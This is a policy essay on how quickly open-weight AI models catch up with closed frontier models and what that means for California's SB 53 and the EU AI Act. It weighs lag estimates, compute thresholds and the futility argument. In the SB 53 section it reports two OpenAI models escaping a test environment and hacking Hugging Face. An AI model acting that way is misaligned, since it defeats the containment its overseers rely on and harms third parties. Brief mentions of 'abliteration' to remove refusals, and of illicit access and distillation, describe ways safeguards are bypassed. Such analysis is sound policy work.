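# Whether obligations on closed frontier AI developers matter when open models follow within months

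## What is being regulated, and how soon do open models catch up?

California and the European Union place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these companies keep their models on their own servers. Other developers, the leading ones mostly Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and change, and within months those models can do much of what the regulated ones could. Critics say the duties are futile because making one company careful with a dangerous capability achieves little if anyone can download the same capability within a year. Defenders answer that the duties produce norms of conduct, tested safeguards and information about risks, which remain useful after the regulated companies lose their lead. Both arguments depend on how long that lead lasts, which several groups have now measured.

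### Closed models, open weights and the two laws

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and outsiders can only send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model or train it further. Publishing the weights alone doesn't meet the standard definition of open source, which also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with such an account.

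The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, add a filter when someone finds a hole, ban a customer or withdraw the model, because every request passes through servers it controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses this control, because people copy them, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore describes the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

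California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk both target rare, very large harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The largest frontier developers must publish how they test for and handle such risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU also requires developers to evaluate their systemic-risk models, reduce the risks they find and protect the weights from theft, but neither law forbids publishing weights.

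Both laws pick out their models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training: above 10^26 in California, above 10^25 in the EU. A developer knows this number before anyone has tested the model, which makes it convenient. It is a rough guide to capability, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026. The two score almost the same on Epoch's index of capability, 150 against 148, on what looks like an elevenfold difference in compute. (Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.)

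### How to measure the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Measuring it means taking an open model's score on some test and finding when a closed model first scored as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first closed model on public sale to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

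The lag then keeps growing until a better open model appears. None had appeared by 3 December, so on that day the best open model was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the closed frontier to 368. An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, so an average over all days is longer. Regulators would most like to know when an open model will reach 368, but no one can measure that yet, and all the published lags describe the past.

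Raschka also gives release-day lags on the same index of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. So American open developers are about three months behind Chinese ones, at least by this measure.

### The main estimates

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to measure how long the best open models had taken to match the best closed models' scores since January 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months, which the headline gave as three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It varied a lot, and was zero for a while in 2024 because the open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model.

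In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This test is lenient, because Epoch re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher actual score raises the lag to six months. The increase from three months to four is poor evidence that the gap is growing, because the method changed and the older figure had a wide interval.

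Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which is similar but based on a different kind of data. Its estimate comes from a fit to the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

Cyber capability is one of the dangers the laws address, and government testers have studied it closely. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to problems that require ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated networks, which a model has to attack from first entry to final goal without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude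 Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months. In its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever seen. The institute warned that the narrowing it found with GLM-5.2 could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

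*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can build complete working attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the paper says the two models have the same kind of ability without showing that they are equally capable. An estimate of the lag from outside the company is slightly longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a version of Epoch's index built only from cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

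The longest of the main estimates comes from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI treats models like pupils and tasks like exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

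pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A statistical fit then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the results, with equal weight for each field. On CAISI's scale 400 points of ability mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points. That is near GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time. GPT-5.5 got 1260, so its odds on a given task were roughly fourteen times as good.

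Two months later, CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June, so it trailed by about six months overall and four months on cyber.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro alone lags behind closed frontier models range from two months to eight. The low end comes from the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. But the company's technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts the model three to six months behind.

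| Basis of the comparison | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement, from the Council on Foreign Relations | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | none matched; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
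| Five fields, CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by letting the questions leak into the training data, but they cannot easily do so with tests they have never seen. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks its own four-month estimate may be too short for that reason. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, for example, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which the model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. Z.ai claimed more for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*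 (2026) reports Z.ai's own score of 84.5% on one cyber benchmark, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag at all on that test.

Old benchmarks also hide differences. When all good models score between 95% and 100%, as they now do on the school-competition mathematics in CAISI's set, a weaker model appears to have caught up because the test has too few hard questions to separate them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure old and new models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. New tests tend to show longer lags. For example, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

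The lag is also longer on long tasks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind on the general index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. A separate test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. The institutes did not convert these gaps into months, and the simulated network had no defenders. Still, a model that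 is close behind on average can be far behind on the few abilities that matter most for an attack.

AISI cautions that it has fewer long tests than short ones, and that a model that stalls halfway through a long test may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at keeping a long plan going. I suspect that for someone worried about unaided attacks, why the model stalled matters less than the fact that it did.

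Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. Testers may be worse than a determined user at finding the prompts, tools and settings that show what an open model can do. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models and says that it probably underestimates them slightly. Prompts matter even in plain mathematics, where GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in CAISI's tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. People can also keep improving an open model after release, so its score on the first day is a minimum.

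Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be another reason the lag is uneven. It should work best on tasks where the finished answer shows most of the skill, and less well on long tasks, where a model has to notice and fix its own mistakes. That would fit the pattern in the cyber tests, but none of these estimates separates the effect of distillation from the effects of better training methods or more compute. If distillation matters a lot, the lag depends partly on which models closed developers sell access to, because distilling a model requires querying it.

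Closed developers often have a stronger model for months before the public can buy it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. Raschka's index measures the lag from the day a closed model goes on public sale, and Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public results. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 newsletter article, argues that American companies' long wait before release "massively flatters the Chinese labs", which spend the same months improving their scores. The lag is longer than every figure given here if it is measured from the day a capability first exists inside a company, but outsiders cannot check how much longer.

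For the end of 2026, the evidence best fits a lag of four to eight months between a closed model's public release and the publication of comparable open weights. The lag is shorter on brief tasks and public benchmarks, and longer on private tests and long, unaided work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is below this range, but the same index put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in the summer, when government testers found it far short of the closed frontier in exploit development and network attacks. A closed developer's own head start also includes the weeks or months it had the model before release.

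## Which open-weight models do the California and EU laws already cover?

SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules can apply to developers of open-weight models as well as closed ones. Coverage under both depends on how much computing power the developer used and, in California, also on its revenue. Most open-weight models fall outside SB 53 because its thresholds are high. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and an open-weight model passed it as early as 2024.

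### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, were above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions don't depend on licence or nationality.

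Several duties begin when a developer deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits this definition better than selling access does, because customers of a closed model can use it but can't copy it. The act makes an exception for giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which covers outside testers. A developer might argue that a "research release" also qualifies, but a public download that anyone can build into a product doesn't fit the exception well.

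The drafters seem to have had open weights in mind. A large frontier developer must publish a risk framework that describes, among other things, how it secures its "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" would be unnecessary if the law were meant only for companies that never release weights.

A developer's obligations depend on its revenue. A large frontier developer must follow its own framework and summarise its risk assessments each time it deploys a new frontier model. A frontier developer with less revenue must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A model card, the description that usually accompanies published weights, can serve as this report if it contains these facts.

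These requirements are easy to reconcile with publishing weights, because the law sets no safety standard of its own. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two days before the legislative session ended, calls the approach "very light-touch": developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An open-weight developer could comply while admitting that anyone can remove its model's safeguards.

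California's law mostly doesn't cover people who modify a published model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars uses far fewer, regardless of how the change affects the model's risk. The original developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version itself, but not when someone else does.

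The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out dangerous information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A large developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because an open-weight model already gives the same answers.

### Why the thresholds are so high

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, on top of the compute test to avoid overburdening startups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million in response to industry opposition, and they also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

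The higher revenue threshold matters for Z.ai because the company would just have passed the original one, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, Z.ai would pass $500 million in 2028 and count as a large frontier developer from 2029, provided it had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The compute test is a bigger obstacle. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that DeepSeek's latest models did not. They also warned that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below the threshold. Some leading closed models may fall below it too, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about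 a third under the threshold.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, widens this gap. SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer uses for its own model and for changes to earlier ones. It doesn't mention the computing power that another company used to build the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that originally took a lot of computing power to develop, while its own total stays low.

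In its findings, the California legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, also contains the procedure for revising the act's definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and hear from the open-source community, among others. The department can only make recommendations, and lawmakers removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

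In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a different extension to SB 53, which would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In July, two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule. This monitoring duty would suit open-weight developers well because they can still fix or withhold a model before its release.

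### The EU's lower threshold

The EU AI Act covers many more models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The provider must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

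The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, which puts its provider under stricter duties, including reporting serious incidents. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, though they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Developers don't avoid these duties by publishing weights either. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers free downloads as well as paid services. The Act binds anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

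The AI Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. It removes only the documentation duties, so developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and pass on the model freely. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use. Collecting personal data in return for access also ends it, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. Many models whose weights are public therefore don't qualify as open source.

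The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. An open-weight developer above the threshold has the same formal duties as a closed one, although some of those duties no longer serve the same purpose once the weights are public. For example, protecting weights from theft makes sense only until the developer releases them.

Exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which its provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include benchmark results and the number of users. This power could matter a great deal for efficient open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with an estimated training compute of little more than half the EU threshold. The Commission could consider designating a model like that, whereas California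 would have to pass a new law to cover it. User numbers are a weak guide for open weights because people who run a model on their own machines don't register with its developer.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

People constantly adapt open-weight models, and EU officials didn't want to treat everyone who does so as the developer of a new model. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but the guidelines use the computing power used for the change as the indicator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute and describes modifications above it as exceptional.

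Those who modify a model often can't know how much compute its original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines set fallback thresholds for this case. For a systemic-risk model, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is roughly the compute used to train a leading Chinese model from late 2024.

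The one-third rule works for someone who uses a lot of compute to make a model more capable, but works badly for someone who makes a model more dangerous with little compute. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests and takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. A person who does this to a systemic-risk model and republishes it has arguably changed its systemic risk a lot, yet falls far below the one-third threshold.

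### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those with systemic-risk models. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means.

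The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories and notes separately that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the main list with no such limit, so they presumably accepted the safety chapter too. We can infer less from a small company's signature, because the Commission's FAQ says the safety chapter is optional for signatories that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model.

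The signatories include both open and closed developers. Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have published open weights, while Anthropic has kept its models closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories, and neither are Meta and Nvidia, two American companies that publish weights. Meta publicly refused to sign.

### Working out the compute

To find out whether a model passes a threshold, outsiders usually have to estimate its training compute. For a language model, a good approximation is

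C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each active parameter takes about two operations to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

"Active" is important here. Many recent models consist of a large number of smaller parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

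6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Its sparse design cut the compute by a factor of 18. If it had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, does use all its parameters for every token. With 15.6 trillion tokens of training data, it comes to

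6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The training compute for Meta's model is almost four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. The EU's AI Act therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, so the open-source exemption can't apply. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before August 2025.

DeepSeek-V3 was the later of the two models and was trained with less than a tenth of the earlier one's compute. With the same number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed to train it on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and about 450 trillion to reach California's.

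The formula covers only the main training run. Both laws also count later training by the same developer, and reinforcement learning now uses a growing share of total compute, so a model close to a threshold might cross it during this later training. Open weights make part of the calculation easier to check because anyone can read the number of parameters from the published files, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's own figure for the amount of training data.

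### The developers of 2026

The table shows which of these tests the main open-weight developers of 2026 meet, with Meta's older model included for comparison. "Unclear" means the available figures aren't enough to tell whether a test is met.

| Developer | Above 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | Above $500 million revenue in 2025 (SB 53) | Above 10^25 FLOP (EU) | On the EU Code's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
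| DeepSeek, China | V3: no. V4 Pro: unclear | unclear | V3: no. V4 Pro: unclear | no |
| Moonshot AI, China | Kimi K2.5: no. K3.1 Pro: unclear | unclear | Kimi K2.5: no. K3.1 Pro: unclear | no |
| Z.ai, China | GLM-5.3: unclear | no | GLM-5.3: unclear | no |
| Alibaba, China | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
| Mistral AI, France | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Amazon, US | Ergo: unclear | yes | Ergo: unclear | yes |
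| Nvidia, US | unclear | yes | unclear | no |
| Meta, US (Llama 3.1 405B, 2024) | no | yes | yes | no |

The table has gaps because both laws depend on a model's training compute, which the developer knows but regulators and the public often have to guess.

Moonshot would have needed only 1.7 times the estimated compute of Kimi K2.5 to cross the EU threshold, but 17 times as much to cross California's. Its newest models have quite plausibly crossed the EU threshold, and much less plausibly California's. DeepSeek's revenue is hard to judge partly because SB 53 adds up the revenues of companies under common control, and DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder.

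Amazon easily passes the revenue test for a large frontier developer. If it used more than 10^26 operations to train Ergo, then publishing the model's weights on 1 December 2026 counted as a deployment by a large frontier developer, and Amazon had to publish a transparency report by that day, with summaries of its risk assessments.

A company can also be covered while its open-weight model is not. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of its big closed models, but SB 53 requires a framework and release reports only for frontier models. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to publish a report when it releases an open-weight model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

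### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test would also have missed efficient developers, since DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. The final law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which brings New York close to California.

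Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California's lawmakers removed an audit requirement from their own bill. The Illinois requirement doesn't cover developers too small to count as large frontier developers. On revenue alone, Z.ai would currently escape the main duties in both California and New York.

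### How open-source developers changed California's bills

SB 53 is compatible with open weights partly because the legislature left out the shutdown requirement in its predecessor, SB 1047. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the requirement might have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of models above the bill's threshold.

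Open-source developers won another change in 2026, this time to the California AI Transparency Act, which requires companies to put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. According to *SB 1000*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the act, a company at the time had to revoke a licence if it knew the licensee had removed the labelling feature. The code-sharing site GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs jointly objected, arguing that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable and that telling users about good practice in the documentation should be enough.

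Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misdescribed how such licences work, and that the AI systems in question weren't free software anyway.

The law California enacted on 30 September, described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), gave the coalition much of what it wanted. A company that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the labelling has 72 hours either to end the licence or to notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it doesn't, the company must tell the attorney general. The company has no duty to monitor licensees. However, lawmakers dropped a threshold of one million users, so the act now covers small developers it previously exempted.

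A third example comes from outside AI. A 2025 California law required operating systems to pass users' age ranges to apps, which volunteer-run projects such as Linux distributions had no practical way to do. CyberInsider (2026) reports that in August the legislature voted without opposition to exempt from the law anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

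In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) draws the general rule from cases like these that obligations should match what a developer knows and controls, and shouldn't make it police every later use. This works well for labels on images, where the company that removed the label is often identifiable and can put it back. It leaves a gap for models that could help with a biological attack, because the developer has no control after release and the person who misuses the model won't file reports. But the rule doesn't excuse the developer from duties before release, when it knows and controls as much as any closed developer.

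### Where the gaps come from

Compute thresholds explain why SB 53 doesn't apply to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and why the EU doesn't presume that the model poses systemic risk. Neither result would have changed if Moonshot had kept the weights private or been based in San Francisco. The model was far below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. With 17 times as much compute, Moonshot would have become a frontier developer under SB 53 even with open weights and headquarters in Beijing. A small closed developer with an equally efficient model would also fall below the thresholds.

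Openness itself causes a different gap, which would remain even if both laws' thresholds fell to zero. Once people can modify a model privately, its developer can't correct their copies, and most of those who modify it operate on too small a scale for either law to treat them as developers. The EU's open-source exemption adds little to this gap, because it only removes paperwork and doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

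On paper, the laws cover developers wherever they are based, but location may greatly affect who complies. None of the four Chinese developers in the table has signed the EU Code. If their newest models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, those companies already have duties under the EU law, and the Commission will have to find another way to check whether they are meeting them.

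## Why do critics call the obligations futile, and when is that right?

The futility argument builds on the gaps in the two laws' coverage. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who wants to misuse AI takes the least guarded model that is capable enough for the job.
2. An open-weight model with the same capability appears L months after the closed one.
3. The law doesn't bind that open-weight model, or has no effect on the copies people have downloaded.
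4. Therefore the law prevents misuse of that capability for at most L months.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and all three are roughly true. The exceptions change how long L is, and for whom.

Some misusers have to wait longer than L because large models are expensive to run. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, gives a rough estimate that running a model with 8 trillion parameters would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. A criminal gang could pay that, but a lone amateur would have to wait for a smaller model or a cheap hosting service. Other misusers don't have to wait. According to Just Security, at least one group got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors while the company was withholding the model from the public.

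The premise that the law doesn't bind the open model is only partly true today, since the EU's rules cover open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP. But it becomes truer the longer the thresholds stay fixed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 53 months, and a developer could then reproduce it with a tenth of the compute in SB 53's threshold.

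### The proliferation problem

The rapid spread of frontier capabilities, which critics cite when they call the obligations futile, first entered the debate as a reason to regulate. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called it the "proliferation problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one cost far less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years.

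Some of the paper's examples were faster. About three months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate it. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, users posted them on public websites within a week. But OpenFold, an open version of DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, took about two years.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments should act before a model's first release, because a dangerous capability would soon reach criminals and hostile states that no regulator can control. They proposed risk assessments, outside scrutiny and, for some models, a delay before publishing the weights, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker fixes it. They also mentioned 10^26 FLOP as a possible marker for the most advanced models, a number California adopted two years later.

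Critics and defenders of the obligations agree that open models follow within months, but they disagree about what the obligations are for. Rapid copying defeats obligations meant to keep a capability away from misusers for good, but it makes early testing more urgent if the purpose is to find out what a model can do before everyone has it.

### What the critics oppose

The best-known critics mostly use the futility argument against bans, licences and export controls. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think it can delay the spread of those capabilities by "a few months" at most. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium.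 AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known. A government that insisted on containment would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models and then on access to capable closed ones. If a cheaper training method then made these restrictions ineffective, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their examples include AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders more time. They also list transparency and auditing among measures both sides of the debate support. Most of SB 53 is compatible with their argument.

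Stout (2026) opposes export controls and bans on open-weight models in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market. Stout argues that export controls at best "buy time", and that their value depends on what the United States does with that time. Weights are much harder to control than machines because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

Stout wants closed developers to take more care, but expects better security practice to work faster than legislation. These developers can see suspicious accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator can. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stout also thinks the leading companies should show they can contain their own models before they ask for limits on other people's.

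The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues against licensing. It appeared in July 2026, after the Trump administration had restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable for about two weeks and had apparently made OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Economist says chip shortages and action against distillation may slow China's pursuit of Mythos, but that this "buys months, or a year at most". It calls a permanent block unworkable. It says a block would also be harmful, because if regulators held back several generations of models and then released them, society would have to adapt to all the changes at once. It still supports testing new models and releasing them to trusted institutions first, and wants formal rules for both.

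Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the argument about substitutes in the case of an American ban on Chinese models. He thinks such a ban would achieve little because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain from some limits on its open competitors.

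None of these writers shows that a duty to publish a risk assessment is futile. Their argument applies only to duties that work by keeping capabilities away from people, and most of SB 53's duties don't work that way.

### A simple model of the benefits

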